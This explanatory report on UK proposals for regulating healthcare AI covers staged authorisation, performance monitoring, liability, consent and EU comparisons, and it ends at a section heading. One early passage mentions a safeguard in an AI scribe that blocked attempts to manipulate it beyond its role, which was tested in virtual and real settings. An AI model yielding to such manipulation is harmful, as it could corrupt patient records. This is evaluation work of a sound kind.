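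A supervised start would make the rules stricter for some products and looser for others. A Class I AI scribe can already be used in hospitals across Great Britain once its maker declares that it meets the requirements, so supervision would be stricter. A cancer detection tool that needs a certificate would reach patients earlier and with less evidence.

The main argument for the scheme is that some evidence can only come from real use. The TORTUS scribe had two safety mechanisms. One removed invented content, and it worked both in a virtual environment and in real consultations. The other blocked attempts to manipulate the scribe into going beyond its role. It worked well in virtual tests but had no significant effect in practice, because real clinicians weren't trying to manipulate the scribe. More virtual testing would not have revealed this. Clare Fripp of Philips, which sells medical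 technology, argued in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* that real-world evidence can also improve products and demonstrate their value.

Earlier access could also help patients if the tool is good. A stroke program that saves lives can't help people who have strokes while its maker waits for a certificate. But nobody knows before certification which tools are good.

The first patients therefore face more uncertainty. Suppose a tool seriously harms one in every 1,000 patients. If a hospital uses it on 300 people, there is about a 74% chance that none of them will be harmed and the tool will look safe. After 3,000 people, the chance of at least one case rises to about 95%, but by then the tool will have harmed three people on average. Ordinary approval has the same problem because tests before sale are often small, but a supervised stage at least makes someone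 responsible for looking for harm.

Supervision may get worse over time. TORTUS achieved a precision score of 0.989 in real use, so the great majority of its output was right. Workshop participants warned that clinicians may check its output less carefully as they come to trust it. A doctor who has read 500 accurate notes may only skim the next one. The tool's record would then look better partly because people were missing its errors. Participants suggested monitoring how long clinicians spend reviewing each output and how much they edit it. These are useful signs, but a short review could also mean that the note was short.

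Choosing well-prepared hospitals should protect the first patients, but it also makes the results harder to apply elsewhere, because these hospitals probably have better data and more staff who understand the software. A fair test would need to include some ordinary hospitals before full authorisation. Their locations would also matter, since patients near the best-equipped hospitals would otherwise get the early benefits and risks.

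Provisional permission may also be hard to withdraw. After a year, a hospital might have reorganised its radiologists' work around the tool and not want to lose it. A regulator could probably still withdraw permission if the evidence showed serious harm. But if the evidence was just incomplete, extending the permission would be easier than ending it, so the maker would have little reason to finish gathering evidence quickly.

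The Commission's proposed safeguards (supervision, tight limits, prepared hospitals and more evidence) mostly deal with harm to the first patients. They do less to ensure that a tool is withdrawn if it performs poorly. For that, the permission would need an end date, and the regulator would have to set the required results at the start. Safe Summarisation's plan already applies this principle to updates, which cannot go ahead if they miss their thresholds. Applying it to a whole product would be tougher on makers, but provisional permission only makes sense if the product must later pass a test.

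Staged authorisation was not one of the three themes of Phase 2. The closest discussion was about DeepX, where participants considered whether a change control plan could gradually reduce how often clinicians have to confirm the tool's answers. The Commission wants wider use of regulatory sandboxes to develop safe ways of putting products into use, so the MHRA could try staged authorisation on a few products before offering it generally. It could also study Japan's existing two-stage approval. *Sharp focus* (Harvey, 2026) argues that conditional authorisation and monitoring could benefit patients and developers, but only if the monitoring is properly enforced and funded.

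### How would anyone notice a decline?

Makers already have to investigate and report serious incidents. The Commission wants them to report more regularly on how their AI devices perform, and wants a process for them to tell the MHRA when performance declines or new risks emerge. It is unclear whether makers would have to report a decline or could choose to, since HTN describes processes "allowing" them to do it.

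According to Robinson, the Commission also wants surveillance to be proportionate to a device's risks, benefits and uncertainty. Makers might have to report often on a new tool for diagnosing cancer, but rarely on an old one for sorting appointments. The MHRA acknowledges that it is not yet clear which aspects of an AI system makers should monitor, how often they should do so, or how large a change should lead to action.

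A decline in an AI tool's performance is hard to detect at a single hospital. Suppose a hospital treats 20 stroke patients a month and its tool normally finds 95% of strokes. It will miss one a month on average, or three if its performance falls to 85%. But a tool that has not declined will still miss three or more in about one month out of 13 by chance, so one bad month is weak evidence of a decline. Combining figures from many hospitals would reveal a general decline much sooner, but it could also hide a serious decline at one hospital that had just bought a new scanner. The MHRA would therefore need both local and national figures.

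Octopath found about 91% of what it was looking for, but its results varied noticeably from week to week, which the case study attributed to changes in the patient population. Eye2Gene's makers may not know whether an answer was right, because few people have the diseases it detects and genetic tests often fail to confirm the diagnosis. When a tool has a lot of data, even a change too small to matter can be statistically detectable. The MHRA concluded that makers should set thresholds according to what matters for patients, but the specific values still have to be chosen.

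Checking generated text takes more human work. Safe Summarisation can automatically measure qualities such as completeness and readability, but its case study found that these scores cannot replace clinicians' judgement. Using a second language model to mark the first one's work was also not enough by itself. Accurx, which sells a scribe, says in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* that it reviews a random sample of notes every month and uses any problems it finds to improve the product. A regulator could require every maker to do something similar, though it would want someone outside the company to check some of the notes.

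The Commission also recommends improving the Yellow Card scheme. Version control would make its reports more useful, since a report that an AI scribe invented a symptom is hard to investigate without knowing which version wrote the note. The public could search for safety information about a particular AI device, including adverse incidents, much as they can already look up reported side effects of medicines. Incident counts could mislead, because a widely used tool in a hospital with careful staff could have more reports than a worse tool that few people use or check.

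Phase 3 of AI Airlock will focus on these problems. Developers, regulators and healthcare organisations will test ways to monitor and manage devices after deployment, and the MHRA planned to select the first group of developers in November 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). The health department is giving the programme £1.2 million a year until 2029, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026). This pays for experiments with a small number of products. Monitoring every AI device in the NHS would be a much larger job, and hospitals would have to do much of it.

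### What happens to makers who break the rules?

The Commission wants the MHRA to have stronger enforcement powers, including fines for makers that fail to meet their legal duties. The agency can already order a product off the market, but fines would give it a less drastic way to respond to a late safety report, especially when hospitals rely on the product. No amount seems to have been proposed. The amount matters because a fine that would ruin a small start-up might have little effect on a multinational.

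ABHI, the trade body, asked for stronger enforcement in its response to the call for evidence. It argued that traditional enforcement focuses on tangible failures, while software does harm less directly, through misleading output, bias or drift. It also called enforcement among self-declared products "especially low-visibility". Its members have a reason to want stronger enforcement, because a company that pays for proper monitoring is at a disadvantage if its competitors can skip it unnoticed.

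If the MHRA could fine a maker whenever its tool's performance declined, the maker would have a reason not to look for a decline. Fining makers that fail to monitor their products, or that find a problem and don't report it, would encourage them to check for problems.

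## What would change for hospitals, clinicians and patients?

Performance reports, fines and advance approval of updates would apply to makers. The second and third chapters of the Commission's report cover the hospitals that buy AI tools, the staff who use them and the patients whose care depends on them. The case for calling the framework comprehensive depends mostly on these chapters, because ordinary device law already covers makers.

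### Sharing out responsibility

The Commission proposes a "shared-responsibility model", in which makers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have their own responsibilities, according to HTN. Providers would check that they are ready to use a product safely, then put risk controls and oversight in place. The MHRA has told professionals to expect better information about AI tools, more training and clearer responsibilities.

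Makers would have to pay more attention to the people who use their products. The Commission wants the MHRA to give makers guidance on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. HSSIB, the safety investigator, particularly welcomed this. A maker following this guidance might test its tool with doctors at the end of a night shift as well as with rested volunteers.

Part of this division would be recorded in the contracts between makers and healthcare providers, which should set out the risk controls and regulatory commitments that each side has accepted. For example, a hospital's AI tool might begin to miss lung cancers after the hospital replaces its scanners. A good contract would require the hospital to tell the maker about the new scanners, and the maker to recheck the tool on their images. The hospital would also have to supply the later diagnoses that the maker needs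 for the check. The Commission hopes that setting out duties in this way will stop frontline staff being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

But a contract mainly binds the two sides that sign it, and one may have much more bargaining power. A small GP practice may have to accept whatever terms the seller offers, while a large hospital group can insist on good ones. In March 2026 the MHRA and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, discussed liability with 18 organisations, including law firms and medical defence unions. Participants said contracts already vary, and that calling a product a "decision support tool" can help push responsibility onto the clinician. Standard terms for the whole NHS would reduce both problems.

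### Are hospitals and their staff ready?

The health department and its counterparts in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland would develop an AI readiness toolkit tailored to specific medical products. Providers would use it to judge whether they can deploy a product safely and what controls they need. For a stroke tool, a hospital might check whether its scanners match those used in the maker's tests, and who would respond if the software failed overnight.

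Providers would also share their methods and risk controls, and in return get access to a repository of emerging practice. This could save hospitals from each designing their own safeguards for the same product. The most useful entries would probably be about failures, which hospitals have the least reason to publicise.

Hospitals would use the toolkit to assess themselves, so it has the same weakness as self-declaration by makers. A hospital that wanted early access to a new model under staged authorisation would have a reason to rate itself generously. CQC inspectors could check its answers, but they would need to know enough about AI to recognise a bad answer.

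Training staff to use AI is hard to get right. In February and March 2026 the MHRA held focus groups with 117 people from 31 professional and provider organisations. Participants worried that staff would trust AI too readily under time pressure, and that trainees who relied on it would never develop their own judgement. They also thought that junior staff might not feel able to challenge a tool their hospital had endorsed. A course on how language models work would do little about this, because it depends on how senior colleagues react to disagreement.

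ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, warns that a "human in the loop" can become a superficial safeguard. The person is nominally responsible for a decision that the software has in practice already settled. A radiologist with 30 seconds for each scan can approve the tool's answer but can't really check it. Meaningful oversight therefore costs staff time, which is one of the things hospitals buy AI to save.

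The Royal College of Radiologists contributed to the Commission and plans to support AI training for doctors, including a national lecture series. Its president, Stephen Harden, said in the college's *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026) that gaps in regulation had kept AI from fulfilling its potential. He expected proper monitoring to give doctors the confidence to use AI, and urged the government to act "without delay".

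### What did the public ask for?

Most of the "more than 12,000 people" who informed the Commission probably answered survey questions. The Health Foundation, its research partner, surveyed 8,000 members of the public and 2,027 NHS staff online between July and October 2025, and another 2,214 UK adults through Ipsos in December. These three samples alone total 12,241 people, and the first survey began before the Commission existed. Surveys can show what a population thinks, but few of these people can have helped develop the proposals.

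The Ipsos sample is the more reliable guide to public opinion, because Ipsos recruits its panel from randomly selected addresses. Respondents were most comfortable with AI for administrative tasks and least comfortable with AI that decides who needs care first. They found every use less acceptable when asked about it without human oversight.

Many respondents also said that AI must be at least as safe as the best healthcare professionals, and a minority thought it would never be safe enough. Most patients don't see the best doctor in the country, so a tool that was better than the average doctor but worse than the best one could help most of them and still fail the first standard.

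More than a quarter of respondents did not know where the NHS uses AI, so many people were judging technology they had not knowingly encountered. Earlier research has the same limitation. The Health Foundation reviewed 32 UK studies of public attitudes and found that most asked about hypothetical situations.

In the workshops, 78 members of the public attended three sessions, where they heard from experts and discussed real uses of AI before agreeing on principles. According to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, accuracy was their top priority and human oversight a critical condition. They wanted regulation to be proportionate to risk and did not want AI to make care worse for any group.

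National Voices, a coalition of health and care charities, held online workshops with 26 people from groups that such research often misses: 11 young people, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. The sample was too small to measure opinion, but participants raised practical problems. Carers feared a two-tier service in which people who struggle with digital systems wait longer. People with a learning disability wanted explanations in plain language and firm limits on AI in high-stakes decisions. Participants wanted to be able to opt out and speak to a person. They cared more about who would be accountable for harm than about how the technology worked.

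### What would patients get?

Many patients believe they are often not told when AI is used in their care. In a Patients Association survey, only 10% of patients said they had been informed about AI in their care, according to Digital Health's *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare* (2026). The survey can't show how many of the others received care involving AI, because patients who aren't told can't easily know.

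The Commission recommends a "proportionate" approach to keeping patients informed. This would create what the press release calls a "new expectation to be informed", which is weaker than a right to refuse. But in an April 2026 YouGov poll of 4,039 adults, 81% wanted professionals to seek their explicit consent before using an ambient scribe, according to Healthcare Management's *Eight in ten people want right to give consent*. Healthwatch England, the statutory champion for patients, commissioned the poll after patients told their local Healthwatch that scribes were causing errors in medical records, according to its *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026).

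Consent is easy to arrange for an AI scribe, because a doctor can ask in a few seconds and type the notes if the patient says no. It is much harder for a tool that reads brain scans, since a stroke patient may be unconscious and every minute of delay can destroy brain tissue. A single rule for all AI would either slow down urgent care or give patients too little choice about everything else. The Commission's word "proportionate" allows consent for scribes and a general notice for scan-reading tools, but it could also allow a general notice, such as a waiting-room poster, for both.

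Patients would also get clearer warnings about safety problems and the searchable information on devices. HSSIB said patients must have easy ways to raise concerns and be able to influence how AI is governed. In its response to the call for evidence, Healthwatch Birmingham & Solihull (2026) argued that patient feedback should be part of long-term monitoring, not just collected after a safety incident. This makes particular sense for scribes, because a patient who reads her record knows what she told the doctor and may be the first to notice that the software invented a symptom.

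The MHRA has said the recommendations could give people more say in how AI is used, but it has not committed to a particular method. Patients would probably have much more influence through a seat on the committee that decides whether to buy a tool than through a feedback form. Denniston, the Commission's chair, was "delighted" with the government's response and told Healthcare Today that it showed ministers had listened to patients and the public as well as to the Commission.

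### Who answers for a wrong output?

The Commission recommends that the health department bring together healthcare organisations from across the UK, so that patients have access to redress if their care "falls below what is reasonably expected". The organisations would still have to work out how to do this, and the recommendation leaves open who would pay. On liability, then, Hughes, the deputy chair, went too far in saying that the recommendations deliver "exactly" the clear accountability patients wanted if things go wrong.

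For now, ordinary negligence law determines who is liable when AI harms a patient. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on harm caused by AI, which is guidance and does not bind the courts. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), two established principles still apply. Under the Bolam test, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way. NHS trusts also have a non-delegable duty of care, so they remain responsible for work they hand to someone else.

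Suppose an AI tool wrongly reports that a chest scan is clear, the radiologist agrees, and the patient turns out to have cancer. A court would ask whether responsible radiologists would have relied on the tool in that way. That question is hard to answer while doctors are still working out how to use the tool, and harder still if the hospital has not told them how accurate it is.

Suppose instead that the tool reports a tumour and the radiologist overrules it. This spares the patient needless tests if the tool was wrong, but if it was right, the patient's lawyer has a dated record of a warning that the radiologist dismissed. Because the radiologist doesn't know at the time whether the tool is right, overruling it may feel riskier than agreeing with it, even when there are good reasons to overrule it. This could weaken the human oversight that the public wants.

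The trust's duty helps patients, because they can usually claim against the hospital and don't have to pursue a software company that may be based abroad. They would still have to prove that substandard care caused the harm. If the hospital chose the tool carefully and the doctor used it sensibly, perhaps nobody in the NHS was negligent, even if the software was plainly wrong. The patient might then have a claim against the maker, but UK law on defective products dates from 1987 and it is unclear how far it covers software on its own. The proposed wording on redress refers to substandard care, so it would not obviously help this patient either.

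Clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for errors that began with the software or the way a hospital installed it. A trust would normally pay the damages for a doctor it employs, but the doctor could still face a complaint to the General Medical Council. Participants in the Ada Lovelace Institute discussion, who included medical defence unions, said that liability often falls on clinicians in practice, although they have little influence over how the software is designed or installed. They suggested placing stronger responsibilities on the software's makers.

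Industry has little interest in new law. The eight organisations at a roundtable held by the MHRA and techUK in February 2026 also raised the danger of liability sinks, but they preferred clearer guidance on where product liability ends and clinical responsibility begins. Both sides have money at stake, because a law that moved liability towards makers would raise software companies' costs and could reduce what medical defence organisations pay.

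On the day the Commission reported, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, published advice on how its indemnity schemes work when AI is involved. The MHRA has also been discussing professional liability since June 2026 with the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the bodies that regulate doctors, nurses and other professionals. The advice and discussions should help staff understand their position, but guidance can't give an injured patient a claim that the law does not recognise.

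### Which AI would stay outside?

Administrative AI is the most common kind of tool that the proposals might miss. The MHRA's guidance only advises users of AI scribes that fall outside device law to consider carefully what they need for safe deployment. These scribes might also be missing from the planned public information, which covers AI-enabled medical devices. Yet errors in medical records prompted Healthwatch England's research, and a scribe that isn't legally a device can still harm a patient by putting the wrong allergy in a summary.

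Some administrative tools also affect patients in important ways. Booking software may determine who gets the earliest appointment, which is close to the use of AI that the public found least acceptable. A hospital could apply the same contract terms and readiness checks to this software as to a diagnostic tool, and NHS clinical safety standards may already cover it. But the toolkit is meant for medical products, so hospitals might have to adapt it themselves.

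The boundary between care and research is also unclear. A hospital that uses a new model under supervision while collecting evidence is treating patients and running something like a study. Unlike ordinary care, research normally needs ethical review. Staged authorisation would make it more pressing to clarify which rules apply. *HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) says the Health Research Authority, which oversees health research, had asked for greater clarity about when work with AI counts as research. It adds that the Commission recognised the authority's role in explaining this, and that the authority has a two-year plan to provide clearer guidance.

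General-purpose chatbots are the largest gap. The shared-responsibility model is designed for products that a provider buys and a professional uses. When someone at home asks a chatbot about chest pain, no contract records the risk controls and no clinician is there to notice a mistake. Participants in the Ada Lovelace Institute discussion were also concerned about AI agents, which can act for a user and might influence health decisions with little professional oversight.

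Ipsos found that people, especially younger ones, already widely use chatbots for health advice, although they trust them less than traditional sources. Trust rose considerably when the NHS or a healthcare professional provided the AI. An NHS chatbot might therefore draw some people towards a tool with better safeguards, but introducing one would not regulate the chatbots they use now.

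## Does accepting the recommendations create rules?

The government accepted 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, but accepting a recommendation puts no duty on anyone outside government. A company selling an AI scribe, for example, had the same legal duties afterwards as before. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) is a policy paper. Some of the next steps it sets out could lead to binding rules within a year or two. Others will take much longer, and many concern hospitals, which device law mostly doesn't cover.

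### Who has to obey what?

Suppose someone proposes that the maker of an AI tool for detecting strokes must tell the MHRA whenever the share of strokes the tool finds falls by five percentage points. How much the proposal affects the maker depends on the form it takes.

When ministers accept a recommendation, they make only a political commitment. Parliament can embarrass them for breaking it, but the MHRA can't penalise makers of healthcare AI for ignoring the recommendation. A later government could drop it without repealing any law.

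If the MHRA puts it in guidance, makers will know that the agency reads their existing duty to monitor devices as covering a fall of that size. Most would comply, because the MHRA also enforces that duty. But a maker could argue that it meets the law in some other way, and a court would then interpret the law itself, using the guidance as an aid at most. Guidance can only explain existing duties, so it can't move a product into a higher risk class or create a new fine.

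Regulations are secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers given by an Act. If ministers put the five-point threshold in regulations, every maker selling such a tool in Great Britain would have to report the fall by law. Parliament can reject regulations of this kind but can't normally amend them.

An Act of Parliament can do almost anything, including placing duties on hospitals or giving patients new rights to compensation, but it would rarely contain a detail like the five-point threshold. More often, it sets out who may make the detailed rules and what they must consider.

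### What can the MHRA do by guidance?

The MHRA can carry out a fair number of the recommendations itself. It can advise makers on human factors, explain which aspects of an AI system they should monitor, improve the Yellow Card scheme and run more sandboxes. It can also clarify how it interprets "direct diagnosis", but it can't change the wording.

The agency has already worked this way with ambient scribes. The Commission's remit included advising on interim guidance for urgent problems, and the government's page on the *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* gave scribes as an example. The MHRA has since published guidance on which scribes count as devices. It could do this without waiting for parliament, but it had to use the existing legal definition. If that definition excludes a scribe that can harm patients, guidance can only advise hospitals to be careful.

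The next guidance will cover how makers manage changes to their devices. The MHRA promised a draft by December 2026 but had not published it when Healthcare Today reported on the plans on 28 October. The draft will be open to comments, so it may change.

This guidance will also need supporting legislation. The draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 would give predetermined change control plans a legal basis for devices that an approved body oversees. Medilink South West's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026* advises health technology companies to assess whether their software processes could support such plans, but warns that the draft may change. If the regulations take effect in June 2027, as lawyers expect, makers could have draft guidance about six months before they can use the plans it describes.

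### Which recommendations need new regulations?

The definition of a medical device and the risk classes are part of the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, so ministers can change them only by amending those Regulations. The MHRA would probably also need an amendment to enforce more frequent performance reports. Staged authorisation would probably need one too for products that require a certificate, because the law currently requires the certificate before sale. A maker can supply an uncertified device for a clinical study, but staged authorisation is meant for ordinary care.

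Ministers can make these amendments under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021. The UK lost its previous means of updating device law when it left the EU. The Act replaced it with powers for the health secretary and Northern Ireland's health department to amend existing regulations, according to DHSC. The Act by itself changed little for device makers. Medilink Midlands, another health technology network, wrote when it became law that much of it "simply sets up powers and frameworks".

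Ministers must consult the public before they use the powers on devices, and their overriding aim must be to safeguard public health. They must also consider how a change would affect the UK's appeal as a place to develop or supply devices, but that appeal alone could not justify a faster route to market.

Ministers might be able to build a system of fines on the existing Act, so fines may be easier to introduce than the Commission's call for stronger powers suggests. Medilink Midlands notes that Part 4 of the Act replaced provisions scattered across other laws with a single enforcement regime for devices. Part 4 already provides for financial penalties as an alternative to prosecution. Ministers may still want wider powers than the Act gives them.

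Acceptance is less definite than it sounds because the government still has to consult. Public bodies in the UK have to consult while their proposals are still open to change, and a court can overturn a decision if the consultation was a formality. The government has accepted that the classification of AI devices should change, but it can't settle on the new classes before it consults. If companies persuaded it to leave many products in Class I, it could still say that it had carried out the recommendation.

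The last major reform of device law suggests how long this might take. *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, by the health minister Baroness Merron (2025), says the MHRA consulted on that reform in 2021 and the government replied in June 2022. The quickest part, on post-market surveillance, took effect in June 2025. The rules on checks before sale reached the draft stage in 2026 and should apply from June 2027. GRIP's *UK MHRA brings in proposals to speed up healthcare* calls this draft the most substantial reform of device regulation since Britain diverged from EU rules after Brexit. The process will have taken four to six years, depending on the part. At the same pace, a consultation that starts in 2027 would produce new risk classes for AI between 2031 and 2033.

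Making the rules could go faster this time. Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026) describes three amendments the government proposed to its Health Bill in September 2026. One would let device law keep up with changing technical standards and international guidelines, and let ministers hold smaller consultations on minor changes. At present, if regulations refer to one edition of a standard on testing software, ministers may have to amend them when a new edition comes out. Under the amendment, the law could follow the new edition automatically. This suits AI, whose standards are still developing, but a manufacturer's duties could then change without a vote in parliament.

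The second amendment would let the MHRA share more information with other UK bodies and foreign regulators. The third would let ministers create the licensing system for devices. Healthcare Today reports that licences would apply to devices that reach the British market through the domestic route, so a product with a CE mark would presumably not need one.

None of this changes the law yet. Pathology in Practice's *Health Bill to include MHRA regulatory reform* notes that the proposals do not immediately change how the UK regulates devices. The Bill had reached the House of Lords by 7 October, the day after the government accepted the recommendations, and UK Parliament papers show a running list of amendments a week later. Even once it passes, ministers would have to write licensing regulations and consult on them before any manufacturer needed a licence.

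### What depends on the NHS and the devolved governments?

The recommendations on readiness, training, contracts and redress depend on organisations that the MHRA does not control. For example, in 2025 an earlier advisory body proposed requiring hospitals and device makers to agree in their contracts how to monitor a device and what to do if it had to be withdrawn. Merron replied that the MHRA thought this belonged in the NHS's purchasing requirements, not in device regulations.

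Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also run their own health services. Ministers in London can change device law for a hospital in Glasgow, but only the Scottish government could order it to complete an AI readiness assessment. The Commission recognised this and asked the UK health department to work with the devolved administrations on the toolkit and on redress. In its guide to the recommendations, the MHRA promises a "coordinated, UK-wide approach". That still needs four governments to agree, and any of them could move more slowly or spend its money on something else.

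In England the health department has more control. It could write the Commission's terms into NHS contracts, or make readiness a condition of funding for AI. A hospital might take such a condition more seriously than guidance, even though it isn't a law. If the government did this, the recommendations on hospitals could take effect before those on risk classes.

Other public bodies have been supportive but have made few measurable commitments. Matt Westmore, chief executive of the Health Research Authority, said it would keep working with the MHRA so that the rules on products and on research stay "clear, proportionate and connected".

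### What has the government promised, and by when?

The government has made some promises with dates and left others open.

| Subject | What the government said it would do | What would make it binding |
|---|---|---|
| AI Airlock Phase 3 | Opened applications on 6 October 2026 | Nothing, because companies volunteer |
| Updates to AI devices | Issue draft guidance by December 2026 | The draft 2026 regulations |
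| Qualification and classification | Start consulting in 2027 | New regulations |
| Staged authorisation | Explore it | Probably new regulations |
| Patient involvement and redress | Work with partners across the health system | NHS contracts and policy, or an Act for new rights |
| All 44 recommendations | Publish a roadmap by spring 2027 | Depends on the recommendation |

Anyone can check in January whether the MHRA has issued its draft guidance, but it is much harder to tell when the government has finished exploring something. If the government explored staged authorisation for two years and then dropped the idea, it would have done what it said it would do next without carrying out the recommendation.

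Robinson reports that the government also wants to spread the benefits of healthcare AI fairly, including to underserved communities. This aim has no date either, and no one could tell whether it had been met without a measure, such as how often hospitals in poorer areas use the best tools.

The roadmap should fill some of these gaps, but until it appears nobody can say when most of the 44 will take effect.

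The MHRA will also need enough people and money. It published its strategy to 2030 on 14 October, eight days after the government's response. The agency aims to become more patient-centred, give patients faster access to treatments, connect more data and have more influence abroad, according to its press release (MHRA, 2026). James Frith, the health innovation minister, said the strategy would help the agency keep pace with AI. Neither he nor the agency's chief executive and chair gave figures for staff or spending in their statements.

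The strategy also covers clinical trials, illegal medicines and a Women's Health Plan, so AI devices will compete with these for the agency's attention. Richard Torbett, who heads the drug industry's trade body, gives the clearest description of how the agency will measure delivery, welcoming "firm service guarantees" and closer working with NICE. Such guarantees usually set a deadline for deciding on an application. This would help companies waiting for a decision, but it could draw staff away from monitoring products already on sale, where there are no applicants to complain about delays.

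Merron says the health department provides most of the money for device regulation and fees cover the rest. The new annual fee should bring in more from companies, and AI Airlock has £1.2 million a year until 2029, but neither is a budget for carrying out the 44 recommendations.

### What happened to the 15 recommendations of 2025?

In March 2025 the government replied to an earlier set of 15 recommendations, on AI as a medical device. They came from the Regulatory Horizons Council, a group of experts that advises the government on rules for new technologies. HTN reported that the government accepted all of them, but Merron's letter accepted ten outright and five "in principle".

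The Council wanted a public register of every AI device on the UK market, with its risk class, intended use and a summary in plain English. Merron accepted this in principle, but said there were no plans to make companies publish the intended use and that the MHRA was "unable to implement it in full at this time". The agency's existing database shows a device's risk class and who is responsible for it. The Council also asked for a long-term funding commitment for the MHRA. The government accepted this in principle too and pointed to £1 million that the NHS had given the agency in 2023 to pilot a sandbox. The other three recommendations concerned contracts, updating products with NHS data, and evidence that a tool would work safely at each hospital before it was used there.

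Even when the government fully accepted a recommendation, it often thought it was already doing what the Council asked. The Council said makers should have to show that they had dealt with bias, and with the risk that a tool works poorly outside the places where it was developed. Merron replied that the 2002 Regulations already required devices to be safe for the people they were meant for, and that the MHRA would add guidance. On training regulators, Merron said the MHRA would expand its AI expertise "within existing resources".

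The stronger surveillance duties took effect in June 2025, as the letter had said they would, but the government had arranged this before it replied. AI Airlock has since moved to a second phase and is starting a third. International reliance and change control plans have gone from intentions to draft regulations, but neither is in force.

In its report 18 months later, the Commission repeated other ideas from the Council, including contracts that divide up responsibility, better public information about devices, and earlier access to products while makers gather more evidence. This shows that a government can accept an idea and still need another body to recommend it again. It doesn't prove that the government ignored the earlier advice, because 18 months is a short time in device regulation and the Commission went into more detail than the Council had.

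The government has also changed direction. In 2025 it accepted that the framework for AI devices should be "legislatively light", and Merron said that changes to the law would remain light-touch. It has now accepted recommendations for stronger enforcement and a new classification system, and it is asking parliament for the power to license devices. This may be justified, since many respondents to the call for evidence thought the existing framework was insufficient. But Keir Starmer's government, which accepted the Council's advice, lasted only until 2026, and a future government could change direction again as easily.

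### A firm commitment or only a plan?

The response is an unusually complete political commitment. Governments often reject some of an advisory body's proposals or take a year to answer. This one replied in 26 days. Tallon said it was accepting the Commission's recommendations "in full" and that there was a "clear plan and oversight structure" for delivering them, whereas a third of the Council's had been accepted only in principle. The government has also promised regular progress updates. Denniston, the Commission's chair, called the new phase of AI Airlock an early sign of a shift in practice. A company planning a product for 2030 could sensibly assume that most of these changes will happen in some form.

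But the response does not change what the law requires of the company today, so the UK did not make new rules in October 2026. The MHRA is careful about this too, and its guides for patients, professionals, hospitals and companies explain what the recommendations "could mean in practice".

The first binding change will probably come from the draft 2026 regulations, which would let some makers use change control plans. In March 2026, six months before the Commission reported, the MHRA was already preparing to put those regulations before parliament. If they take effect in June 2027, the UK will have a new rule for AI devices, but the government's decision to accept the recommendations will have contributed little to it.

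## How does the European Union regulate AI in healthcare?

The European Union has two sets of binding rules for medical AI. Its medical device law has applied since 2021 and includes a rule written for software, which Britain's 2002 regulations lack. The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, adds duties for companies that make AI and hospitals that use it, but most of those duties will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

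### Device law and its rule for software

The European Union's main law on medical devices is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually known as the Medical Device Regulation. A related regulation, 2017/746, covers tests on samples from the body, such as blood or tissue, and the software that interprets them.

In Great Britain, the class of a diagnostic program depends on whether it allows "direct diagnosis". The EU's Rule 11 is broader and covers any software that provides information people use to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so a maker gains little by promising that a radiologist will always make the final diagnosis. Such software is in Class IIa by default, Class IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious decline in someone's health, and Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that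 monitors processes in the body is in Class IIa or IIb. All other software is in Class I.

For devices in Class IIa and above, a notified body must assess the product and the maker's quality system before sale. It then audits the maker every year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Certificates last at most five years. The maker must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died, and regularly update a report on the product's safety. EU device law therefore covers a product long after its first sale. But its requirements apply to software in general and don't specify how a maker should choose training data or help clinicians catch a model's mistakes.

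Rule 11 has also been slow to take full effect. The European Commission said that stricter requirements, limited capacity at notified bodies and poorly prepared manufacturers had created a risk of shortages. The EU therefore extended the transition for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class. A company that self-declared its software before May 2021 may be able to sell it until December 2028 if it has applied for a certificate and has not significantly changed the design. Some self-declared diagnostic software may still be on sale in the EU, as it is in Britain.

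### What the AI Act requires of makers

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers AI in many fields, from recruitment to policing, and applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. An AI-enabled medical device is generally high-risk if a notified body must assess it before sale, as the law firm Osborne Clarke also explains. Most AI devices in Class IIa or above will be high-risk, and most in Class I will not. A maker whose product stays in Class I under Rule 11 therefore usually avoids both the notified body and the high-risk duties.

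| Subject | What the maker of a high-risk device must do |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the product's life |
| Data governance | Use data that represent the intended patients well enough, and examine them for bias |
| Logging | Build the system to record events automatically, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
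| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override it or stop it |
| Accuracy and security | State how accurate the system is, and protect it against errors and attacks |
| Instructions | Tell users about the system's purpose, known limitations and need for supervision |

Makers already do some of this under device law, which also requires risk management and technical documentation. The AI Act's data rules add the most to these requirements. If a company trained a skin cancer tool almost entirely on patients with light skin, it would have to address the gap in its data or limit the tool's purpose. But the Act sets no maximum difference in accuracy between groups, so assessors will have to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

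A company can't check for such a gap without information about the patients. In 2026 the EU made these checks easier by letting makers and hospitals use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

A company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The UK has accepted the idea of stronger fines for makers, but the EU has already set its maximum fines in law.

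### What it requires of hospitals

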